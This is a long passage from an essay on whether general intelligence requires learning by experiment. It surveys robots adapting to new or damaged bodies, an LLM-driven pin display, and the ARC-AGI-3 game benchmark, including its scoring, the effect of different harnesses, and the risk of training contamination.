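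The newt acts, and each miss gives it evidence of the error, but it doesn't correct its aim. When experimenters turned a rotated eye back to its normal position, normal behaviour returned. An animal that had learned to compensate should have started missing in the opposite direction. The newt is like the computer that kept moving the wrong joint after a technician swapped two of its wires. It shows that acting and observing are not enough without learning, as stated in premise 4.

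People adapt much better. In the 1890s, the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down. At first he reached the wrong way, but over several days he learned to move about and handle things. He knew what the lenses did, so he could have reasoned that he should reach up for whatever looked low. Knowing this didn't make his movements fluent straight away, which suggests that practice taught him something he didn't get from knowing how the lenses worked.

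Whether an animal can adjust to a changed body depends on its age and on which connections the change affects, not simply on whether it is a mammal or an amphibian. Sperry crossed sensory nerves in rats, and the title of his 1942 abstract, listed by UNCW, a university in North Carolina, reports the "fixed persistence" of reflexes that had become "extremely maladaptive". In frogs, one visual pathway does respond to experience. *Abnormal visual input leads to development of abnormal axon* reports that if an experimenter turns one eye of a tadpole, fibres in that pathway end in new places, so that the brain's maps from the two eyes agree. This agreement doesn't mean that the frog aims correctly.

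### An extra thumb

The Third Thumb is a robotic thumb that straps to the side of the right hand, opposite the natural thumb. The wearer presses with the right foot to pull it across the palm and with the left foot to pull it up towards the fingers. *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device* (Clode, Dowdall and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 596 people aged 3 to 96 at a public science exhibition, and all but four could wear and control it.

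The others had up to a minute to get used to the Thumb, then a minute to move objects into a basket. In one task, 333 people picked up pegs with the Thumb alone. In another, 246 people used it together with their own fingers to pick up foam shapes. About 98 percent succeeded, with a median time of four seconds per object. Of the 13 who failed, ten didn't use the Thumb in the task, possibly because they misunderstood the instructions.

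This is quick learning, but the Thumb is easy to learn. *Intrinsic somatosensory feedback supports motor control and learning* explains that the Thumb's position is proportional to the pressure, and that the same pressure always gives the same position. Before the task, an experimenter also asked each person to press with the left foot and then the right. Two presses are enough to show which foot does what, and the experimenter could have explained it instead. People still had to learn how hard to press and when.

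Clode and colleagues had no comparison group given an explanation but no practice, so their results can't show how much the practice contributed. Years of using hands and feet presumably also helped. Children aged 11 and under did worse than older children, and the youngest did worst, but skilled work or hobbies involving the hands made no clear difference. The trial shows that people can use a new body part almost at once when its controls are simple and somebody shows them what to press.

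### Five minutes of random movement

Human infants have less help in learning how their limbs work. *Goal-related feedback guides motor exploration and redundancy resolution* describes a phase in which infants seem to move at random. The psychologist Jean Piaget suggested that they use this phase to learn an inverse model, which gives the command needed to produce a desired movement, and that purposeful action comes later. Roboticists call the machine version motor babbling.

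Marjaninejad, Urbina-Meléndez and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Functional Locomotion in a Tendon-Driven Limb via Limited Experience*, tried this on a real robotic leg with two joints and three motors. Each motor pulls a tendon. One tendon moves only the upper joint, while the other two move both joints, so a table that matches each motor to one joint would not be enough. The leg learns in four steps:

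1. For five minutes, the computer sends random currents to the motors and records the angle, speed and acceleration of each joint.
2. A neural network learns to work backwards from these six numbers to the three currents that produced them.
3. The computer chooses ten numbers at random that define a repeating movement. The network supplies the currents, the leg makes the movement twenty times, and the score is how far the foot pushes a treadmill belt.
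4. Once a movement pushes the belt 64 millimetres, the computer starts trying variations on the best movement so far, making smaller changes as the score improves. It adds the data from every attempt, good or bad, to the network's training.

All 15 runs passed 64 millimetres, typically after about 15 attempts. The best attempt in a run was typically about the 24th. The median best distance was 188 millimetres, or a little over 9 millimetres per step. The leg had learned a useful but not very effective movement. A carriage held the leg up, so it never had to balance.

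USC Viterbi reports that the leg learned without any computer simulation, before or during learning. Marjaninejad prefers this approach for a reason close to premise 1, arguing that programmers can write code for many situations but not all of them, so a robot that relies entirely on their programs will eventually fail.

But random movement is an inefficient way to gather data. In 84.3 percent of the readings, at least one joint was within 5 percent of its limit. *insideOut* explains the same problem in another tendon-driven limb, where one motor usually dominates, flips the limb to one side and holds it there. It avoids this by choosing random commands that don't let any motor dominate. *Brain-Body-Task Co-Adaptation can Improve Autonomous Learning and Speed of Bipedal Walking* likewise distinguishes "naïve" babbling from "natural" babbling, which suits the way the legs move. Both methods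 improve random trials by building in some knowledge of the body.

The leg's learning also carried over to new movements. After practising 30 random movements in the air, the leg attempted 30 others it had never made. Its median squared error on these was 75 percent lower than with babbling alone.

Azadjou, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware Implementation of a Zero-Prior-Knowledge Approach to Lifelong Learning in Kinematic Control*, extended the method to a robot with four such legs and twelve motors in total. They report five minutes of babbling in their results but 60 seconds in their methods section. After 15 practice runs of 20 seconds each, the average error in the joint angles had fallen from 65.4 degrees to 9.3. But the robot hung in the air throughout, and the engineers supplied the movement it had to copy, so it learned to control its legs without learning to walk.

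### Choosing the most informative movement

A robot can learn more from each trial by choosing its movements carefully. *Resilient Machines* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints that works out its own shape from sixteen movements. It starts with a random movement and records how its body tilts. It then generates fifteen self-models, each a simulated robot with a different arrangement of limbs, and adjusts them to fit the data. Next, it searches for the movement for which the models' predictions differ most, makes that movement, and uses the result to improve the models. After sixteen rounds, it develops a gait in simulation using the best model, then tries the gait on the floor.

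Suppose three models predict that bending a front knee will tilt the body by 5, 5 and 6 degrees, and that moving a rear hip will tilt it by −10, 0 and 12 degrees. Moving the hip is the more useful test, because whatever tilt the sensor measures, at least two of the models will be wrong by 5 degrees or more.

Bongard and colleagues compared this method with two others that used the same number of movements but chose them at random. They ran each method 30 times:

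| Method | Runs that found the right arrangement of limbs | Average error before damage | Average error after damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements, then modelling | 7 of 30 | 9.6 cm | 5.6 cm |
| Random movements alternating with modelling | 8 of 30 | 9.7 cm | 4.6 cm |
| Movements chosen for disagreement | 13 of 30 | 7.3 cm | 2.2 cm |

The first difference could be partly luck, since there were only 30 runs, but the differences in error are harder to attribute to luck. They are direct evidence that a learner learns more from movements it chooses for the information they provide. Even so, the best method got the arrangement wrong in more than half of its runs. The robot's later gaits relied on a model from the run whose competing models agreed most closely. Agreement was a useful guide because closer agreement tended to go with greater accuracy, and the robot could measure it without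 knowing its true shape.

In the damage test, the robot lost the lower part of one leg. It started from its model of the intact body and had to find only the new lengths of its limbs, not their arrangement. It then developed a limping gait that moved it forward.

Sixteen movements were enough only because each run also included about 250,000 simulations using the robot's self-models. Engineers supplied the simulator's physics and the list of possible limbs. The robot learned by trial only which of the bodies they had allowed for was its own.

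### A stored map of 13,000 gaits

A robot can also do most of its practice before anything goes wrong. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, simulated millions of ways for a six-legged robot to walk with its body intact. They sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot spent on the ground, using five levels from never to always, which gives 5^6 = 15,625 possible combinations. They kept the fastest gait found for each combination and ended up with about 13,000 gaits.

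When the real robot slows down, it picks a promising gait from the map, tries it for a few seconds and measures its speed. It then revises its prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones. It stops searching when a gait reaches at least 90 percent of the highest speed still predicted for any gait on the map.

Suppose gaits A and B are similar, with predicted speeds of 0.30 and 0.29 metres per second, while the very different gaits C and D have predicted speeds of 0.25 and 0.24. The robot tries A, which relies on a missing leg, and reaches only 0.04. It lowers its prediction for B to perhaps 0.06 without trying it, and moves on to C. If C reaches 0.23, the robot can stop, because that is more than 90 percent of the 0.24 predicted for D. The actual method also favours gaits whose speed is more uncertain, so the robot sometimes tries a gait mainly to gain information.

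Cully and colleagues shortened, disconnected or removed some of a robot's legs. With its standard gait, the damaged robot walked at only 0.03 to 0.05 metres per second. After a median of eight trials, which took about 66 seconds, it had found gaits with median speeds between 0.17 and 0.24 metres per second. An earlier algorithm by two of the same researchers and a colleague needed 20 minutes to raise a five-legged robot's speed from 0.08 to 0.18 metres per second, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Hexapod Figures Out How to Walk After You Chop Its Leg Off*.

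The robot needed the map from its earlier practice to find a working gait. Each gait has 36 adjustable numbers. With ten settings for each, there would be 10^36 possible gaits, and picking one would take about 120 bits. Picking one of the map's 13,000 takes about 14. When Cully and colleagues ran a standard search over the 36 numbers without the map, it found no gait that worked. But the map was of an intact robot, so the robot also needed trials to find out which gaits still worked after the damage.

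This method suits a damaged body better than a new one. A robot with a broken leg can choose from gaits for the body it used to have, but the payroll computer has no earlier gaits to choose from. Bongard ran an experiment closer to the computer's case, in which simulated robots gained legs during their lifetimes. *Bringing Up Robots* (Saunders, 2011) describes snakelike robots that first learned to move towards a light by bending their spines, then grew legs and had only to learn to balance. They learned to walk in minutes, while robots with legs from the start took hours.

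Those legs were foreseen, though. An evolutionary search tested many controllers, recombined the best and repeated this over generations of simulated robots, so the final controllers came from earlier ones that had already done well in bodies that grew legs. Bongard's real robots had legs from the start, held out flat and then gradually lowered. The result supports learning in stages more than learning by experiment.

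### A hundred thousand simulated bodies

Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained LocoFormer, a neural network from the robotics company Skild AI, to control new bodies by having it practise on many others. It practised on about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. A program generated the robots and varied their joints, weights and motor strengths, among other things.

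During training, the network often got several attempts with the same body and could use information from earlier ones. It was trained to maximise the total reward over all the attempts, so a failed attempt could be worthwhile if it led to better ones later. For example, a cautious gait that scores 5 in each of three attempts earns 15 in total, while a bolder start that scores 1 but allows scores of 8 and 9 afterwards earns 18. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a body through in-context learning. A version with six layers can use up to about 18 seconds of its own movements, whereas earlier controllers typically used a fraction of a second.

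Liu and colleagues tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that it had not trained on. The score is how far a robot travelled towards a goal, as a fraction of the distance. The table gives the average for all ten and the result for TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles:

| Controller | Average of ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
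| LocoFormer, 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Description of the body, short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Specialist trained on that robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The third controller comes close to a test of a manual against experience. It received details of each robot's joints and limbs but had a much shorter memory, and TRON1 barely moved under its control. The comparison is imperfect because the description covered the robot's geometry but not everything else that varied, such as its weight, and a complete manual might have helped more. The result still suggests that several seconds of moving a body can be more useful than an accurate but partial description of it.

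On real robots, the network coped with changes that were not in its training. When engineers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then learned within two or three seconds to walk on the other three legs. A two-legged robot with no ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. After engineers cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds (tens of seconds, according to a caption) and then began to walk on its knees with large swings of the thighs. Liu and colleagues report no success rates for these demonstrations.

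Another demonstration fits the revised premise 3 unusually well. Engineers disabled a rolling robot's wheels in software, and the robot switched to walking. If it had been standing still, its sensors would probably have read the same whether the wheels worked or not. The robot's control network could detect the fault because its commands to the wheels no longer had their usual effect.

But most of the robot's ability to walk came from its training. The network also didn't have to work out any wiring, because engineers had given every joint a place in a common list and matched each robot's motors to it. They also designed the family of practice robots by hand, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a family may be hard to design for other skills.

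Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots*, built robots from modules that people can rearrange into different bodies. Each module is a pair of rigid links with one motor, a battery and a processor, and it can roll, turn and jump on its own. People can bolt two modules together in 435 ways, and up to five in hundreds of billions of ways. The robots ran over grass, gravel and mud as soon as people had assembled them. This is weak evidence for learning by experiment, because a computer had trained a separate controller in simulation for each body before anyone built that body.

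Yu and colleagues' damage test is more relevant. They trained one controller on data from a five-module robot in four states: intact, missing one limb, missing both hind limbs, and reduced to a single module. The controller's input did not specify which state the robot was in. It kept sending commands to detached modules and had to infer the damage from what happened. On the physical robot, it outperformed the original controller after three amputations it had not trained on, but these removed the same kinds of parts as in training, with cuts in new places. The test therefore shows that the controller can adapt to variations on familiar damage, but not that it can adapt to an unforeseen body.

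### A language model with 900 pins

Clarke's *I Gave an AI a Body* (March 2026) describes a project at the MIT Media Lab in which an agent based on the language model Claude Opus 4.5 controls a table-top grid of 30 by 30 motorised pins. Nobody had trained the system to control a body, and the only task Clarke set it was to discover who it was through this physical form.

The agent first wrote a program that made all 900 pins rise and fall slowly, as if breathing. It then raised the outer ring of pins, which it described as exploring its edges. New movements took 30 to 45 seconds, most of which the model spent generating them, so the agent proposed preparing a set of gestures in advance. In a later procedure, it makes several versions of a gesture, records each on video, scores them for emotional authenticity and distinctiveness, and keeps the best.

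Making several versions and choosing one based on a video is a simple form of learning by experiment. The agent also stores notes in files, so what it learns can outlast a session. But it had the display's source code from the start, which specified how to move any pin. The agent also scored its own gestures, with no outside measure of success such as distance travelled or objects moved. The project shows that a language model can use an unfamiliar body when it has good documentation, but not whether the agent could have worked out the controls without any.

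### Preparation and trial

The studies differ most in what the learner had before its body changed:

| Case | Supplied by people | Learned beforehand | Found in the changed body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Thumb | Simple controls and a demonstration | Years of using hands and feet | How hard to press, and when |
| Tendon-driven leg | Support, a type of movement, a score | Nothing | What the motors do, and a way to push the belt |
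| Self-modelling robot | A simulator and a set of possible bodies | For the damage test, its intact shape | Its shape, then the length of the broken leg |
| Six-legged robot | A simulator of the intact body | About 13,000 gaits | Which gait still works |
| LocoFormer | Labelled joints and a command to walk | Control of about 100,000 simulated robots | How the present body responds |
| Modular robot | Labelled modules | Control in four states of damage | Which modules still respond |
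| Pin display | Source code | A language model's general training | Which gestures to keep |

The study of the tendon-driven leg is the clearest support for premise 3, because the leg had no simulator or earlier practice. But an engineer could have measured the tendons and written the model by hand, so even this study doesn't show that the facts could only have come from trials.

The studies also differ in whether the learner experiments. The self-modelling robot clearly does, since it picks movements for which its models predict different results. The six-legged robot does so some of the time. LocoFormer's training rewards useful exploration, but a robot that is only trying to walk also produces information with every step, and Liu and colleagues don't show that LocoFormer ever moves in order to learn something. A defender of the argument could widen "experiment" to include learning from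 the results of any action. The conclusion would then be easier to support, but it would also be closer to the claim that general intelligence requires feedback.

The payroll computer would face a harder task than any of these robots. It has to find out what its motors do and learn to balance, with no support and no practice on other legs. The tendon-driven leg also had no earlier practice, but it couldn't fall, and the network controlling LocoFormer's robots, which could fall, had practised on thousands of other bodies. None of these studies tested a machine under all the conditions the computer would face.

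## Unfamiliar games as a test of learning by experiment

Researchers can't easily give a robot legs that its makers didn't foresee, because the makers usually run the experiment. Game designers can come closer to such a test by writing games in secret and giving them to systems that other people built. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of such games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 to test whether a player can discover the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by acting in it.

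### Playing without instructions

The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A game that allowed all of these would offer 5 + 1 + 4,096 = 4,102 possible actions on every turn. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

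Nobody tells the player what the actions do or what counts as winning. The designers also left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They did assume some prior knowledge, for example that objects persist and collide, that things fall, and that some objects pursue goals.

One of the games, called s5i5, resembles the wiring problem. The player can lengthen, shorten or rotate coloured mechanisms by clicking on controls elsewhere in the grid. A player who clicks on a control and sees a mechanism grow has learned one row of a table matching controls to their effects, much as the computer does when it moves a motor and a joint angle changes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces notes that OpenAI's model Astra wrote during this game. One note lists operations with the coordinates of their controls, such as rotation at (49,18). Another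 gives a plan for the eighth level: extend mechanism 8 to length 3, retract mechanism 10 to length 2, then shorten mechanism 8 to length 1.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. Astra played tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, in a set-up that let it write and run programs. It first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what happened. Such a check can show a player that a rule it inferred on an early level is wrong.

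The designers also tried to prevent players from solving levels by luck. They required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but allowed a higher rate for introductory levels. For example, random play solves the first level of a game called ls20 once in 355 attempts.

### Counting actions

To find out how many actions people need, the foundation invited 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. They tried 414 candidate games, with ten people assigned to each. A game qualified only if at least two of its ten testers finished every level the first time they saw the game. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates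 from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a player finishes a level in a actions, and the median among the testers who finished it is h, the player scores

(h/a)²

for that level. A player that beats the median can earn slightly more than full marks for the level, but extra marks can't make up for levels that it never finishes. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, their weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15.

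Suppose the medians for the first three levels are 10, 20 and 30 actions, and a model needs 10, 40 and 120 before getting stuck on the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, so its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 ≈ 0.11.

It finished three of the five levels but scores only 11 percent. To limit the cost of testing, the foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that finished the level at that point would score only 4 percent for it, so exhaustive trial and error adds very little to the score.

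A preview competition in 2025, with three public and three hidden games, allowed much more trial and error. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a system could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game. The winner, which scored 12.58 percent, used a neural network to predict which actions would change the picture. The runner-up, which scored 6.71 percent, built a map of the states it had seen. Both experimented, exploring as widely as they could in the hope of finding a winning sequence by chance, but they gained little from each trial.

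Thinking doesn't count as an action, so the score measures how much a player learns from each action and ignores how much computation that takes. A model can reason for as long as its operator is willing to pay. One of Astra's runs on the 55 games used for testing commercial models cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

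### From 0.5 percent to 100

In the April revision of the foundation's paper, the best model at release scored 0.50 percent. By November 2026, the scores listed in ARC Prize's *Results* had reached the maximum:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
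| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the foundation tested the model at only one setting because time was short, so 30.16 percent may not have been its best score. The list of results doesn't identify the harness used for each score, but its figure for Astra matches the Provider Adapter result, so the October and November scores probably come from that kind of set-up too.

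The improvement isn't universal. Inkling 2 Small, a model released in November, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the solver infers a rule from finished examples, but only 2.55 percent on the games. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar gap in July, scoring 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78 percent on the games. Inferring a rule from examples someone else chose seems to be a different skill from discovering one by acting, though part of Sol's gap came from its harness.

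### What a harness keeps

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It sends the model each new picture, passes the model's action to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play the model sees on the next turn. The model's weights stay fixed as it plays, so anything it has learned about the game must be in what the harness gives back to it.

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that the official harness lost information in two ways. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a full picture takes 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most 42 pictures. By the fiftieth turn, the result of the model's first trial might already have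 been dropped.

OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of deleting its beginning. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI measured this itself and had an interest in the outcome. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that it uses a standard approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

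With Astra, the foundation ran the comparison itself. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compacts long conversations. The two headline figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is just as clear when the setting is the same:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
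|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

This is unusually direct evidence for premise 4, that a system must retain and use its results to benefit from its trials. With the same model and games in both columns, Astra did far better when it kept more of what it had worked out. The comparison doesn't show which feature mattered more, because the Provider Adapter changes two things at once. With reasoning set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so the large gap in that row may be mostly due to compaction.

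The Standard figure measures both how well a model discovers rules and how well it writes down what it will need later. The Provider Adapter figure measures the model together with a memory that its developer designed for it. In a related distinction, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats a game with a different description, or without its pictures, as a different environment, even if the underlying task is the same.

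Models should be compared using the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. With the same harness, the scores are 62.7 and 7.8, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

But better memory is different from help with the games. The Provider Adapter, as the foundation describes it, preserves and summarises the model's own work and supplies no strategies. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, but that description fits some other harnesses better. A harness built at Duke University by researchers who knew three of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, while the same model scored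 0 on another game with or without the harness. The researchers deserve part of the credit for the success on the first game, as does the engineer who connected a chess program's training procedure to the legs for what followed.

### Can a system with fixed weights learn?

A few trials in s5i5 enabled Astra to operate mechanisms that it couldn't have operated on the first turn. The model and its notes together learned this, though the model's weights didn't change.

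The notes last only as long as the game, like a table of motors that the computer loses when its session ends. Saving the notes in a file would fix this. It would be odd if saving them decided whether Astra had learned anything in the first game, so it seems better to say that Astra learned something and then lost it.

The 2025 competition also suggests that changing weights doesn't make a system a good experimenter. The winning system used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights, but still searched mostly by brute force. Its score of 12.58 percent isn't directly comparable with Astra's scores because the games and scoring differed.

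A network can learn to experiment without running experiments of its own. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate records of an expert who intervened on variables to find out what caused what, and then used the answer to reach a goal. The agents never acted during training. When they could act, they experimented on new problems, and found and used causal links that had never occurred in the records. Language models trained only to predict text could also extend such strategies to new cases if the prompt included examples of experimentation with explanations.

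Similarly, a computer with legs could learn how to experiment from logs of other machines testing their motors, then test its own when they turned out to be wired differently. This result is consistent with the argument that general intelligence requires the ability to learn by experiment, because the argument doesn't require a system to have acquired that ability by experimenting. Nor does the result show that watching is enough to discover causes, since the records contained interventions by others and the agents still had to make their own at test time.

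Language models' early results were much weaker when they had no examples to follow. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a simple problem with several buttons that give rewards at different, unknown rates. A player has to try the buttons often enough to find the best one, then keep pressing it.

A player can easily get stuck on the worse option. Suppose one button gives 1 point 60 percent of the time and another gives 1 point 40 percent of the time. A player tries each once, then always presses the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the better button gives nothing on its first press and the worse one gives a point. The worse button's average can then never fall to zero, so the player never tries the better one again. Over the next hundred presses, it scores an average of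 20 points fewer than it would have by pressing the better button. This player resembles the dogmatic agent that never moves its legs, except that it is stuck because of one unlucky trial rather than a bad prior.

In 2024, only one of the arrangements that Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried produced satisfactory exploration. In that arrangement, GPT-4 reasoned step by step and relied on outside software to summarise the results so far.

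Astra's results are a large advance on this, but they don't show that the problem with the buttons is solved. At its maximum reasoning setting and with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The games are deterministic, so if a key moves a square to the left once, it will do so again in the same situation, and one trial is often enough. Unlike the computer with a noisy joint sensor, a player never has to decide whether a bad result was bad luck.

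### Notes, programs and changing weights

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that systems trained mainly on human data will be limited by what people already know. They want agents to learn continually from the results of their actions, with rewards that come from the environment rather than human judgements. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks them. They also argue that language models can't adapt over months or years because they typically handle short exchanges and retain little from one to the next.

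The strongest reply is that the weights don't need to change if the system has a good memory. Suppose the computer with legs writes down six joint angles and a tilt, in four characters each, ten times a second. It would produce 280 characters a second and fill a 175,000-character record in a little over ten minutes. But it doesn't need to keep it all. The wiring fits into six bytes, and a rule for balancing might need only a short formula and a number for how hard to push. Astra did something similar in tu93 when it stored what it had learned as programs it could run again.

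Some skills are harder to write down. After months of walking, a person can tell from a slight give underfoot that a floorboard is loose, without being able to explain how. The computer might not manage to put such a skill into notes or a short program. It could instead use its tools to train a second, smaller network on its records and save that network. The main model's weights would stay fixed, but the system would now include weights that change with experience.

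This defends fixed weights but makes the issue partly a dispute about words. Silver and Sutton are right that a system has to store what it learns in a form it can use later, but their critics can reply that the storage need not be in the original network. The remaining question is which kind of storage works best in practice over months or years. The games don't test this, because the median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes and no game requires anything learned in another.

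### How unforeseen were the games?

A player may need few actions because it experiments well, or because it has seen something similar and already suspects what the controls do. In the extreme case, it doesn't need to experiment at all. The foundation released a program that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying moves that people made. This program is a small version of Block's table of stored answers, and it would be useless in a new game.

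The foundation therefore never uses scores on the 25 public games as official results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system by Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati, as reaching 100 percent on those games in July 2026. Its builders reported that score themselves and could have studied the games beforehand. The official scores come from private games, which the designers made harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

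Keeping the games private prevents memorisation, but developers could still train a model on huge numbers of similar games. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. While working on a puzzle from one of those tests, Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, although the prompt didn't mention this number code for colours. The format of ARC-AGI-3 has been public since 2025, and a model can generate and solve millions of practice games. Outsiders can't easily check how many such games Astra or its successors practised on.

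Such training would make a high score weaker evidence of generality, but the model would still need to experiment. LocoFormer trained on about 100,000 simulated robots and still had to learn how each new body responded. Similarly, a model trained on a million games would have learned that keys often move something and that coloured bars often measure something, but it would still need a few trials to learn which key did what in a new game. It would have learned how to experiment within a family of games its makers had foreseen.

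A sharper test would use matched pairs of games, like the two ways of wiring a knee, so that a player relying on resemblance would do badly in one game of each pair.

Herbert Roitblat (2025) makes a more general objection in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. He argues that solving a problem doesn't show how a system solved it, because a method that works only on the test can produce the same score as a general one. This is true of the score alone, but there is other evidence about Astra. Its notes record hypotheses and plans, and its programs checked predictions against results. The notes may be incomplete, because much of the model's reasoning is hidden.

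Roitblat also argues that people usually do the hardest part of solving a problem, which is giving it a clear structure, before a machine starts work. This criticism partly applies to the games. Each has a fixed set of actions and a definite way to win. The official prompt also told the models that they were playing a game and that their goal was to win, whereas nobody told the payroll computer that it had new controls worth trying. Mistakes also do little harm in the games, and some have an undo key, so they don't test whether a player knows when a trial is too dangerous.

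The foundation has not claimed that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, and it notes that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Even a perfect score couldn't show that general intelligence *requires* learning by experiment, because the designers built the games to require exploration. GPT-5.6 Sol is a better case for that question. By OpenAI's account, it had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and could beat several commercial video games at a time when it scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who calls that model generally intelligent because of its mathematics has to accept that a generally intelligent system can be poor at learning by experiment. But when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning, its score on the public games nearly tripled, so its difficulty was at least partly that it couldn't remember its results.
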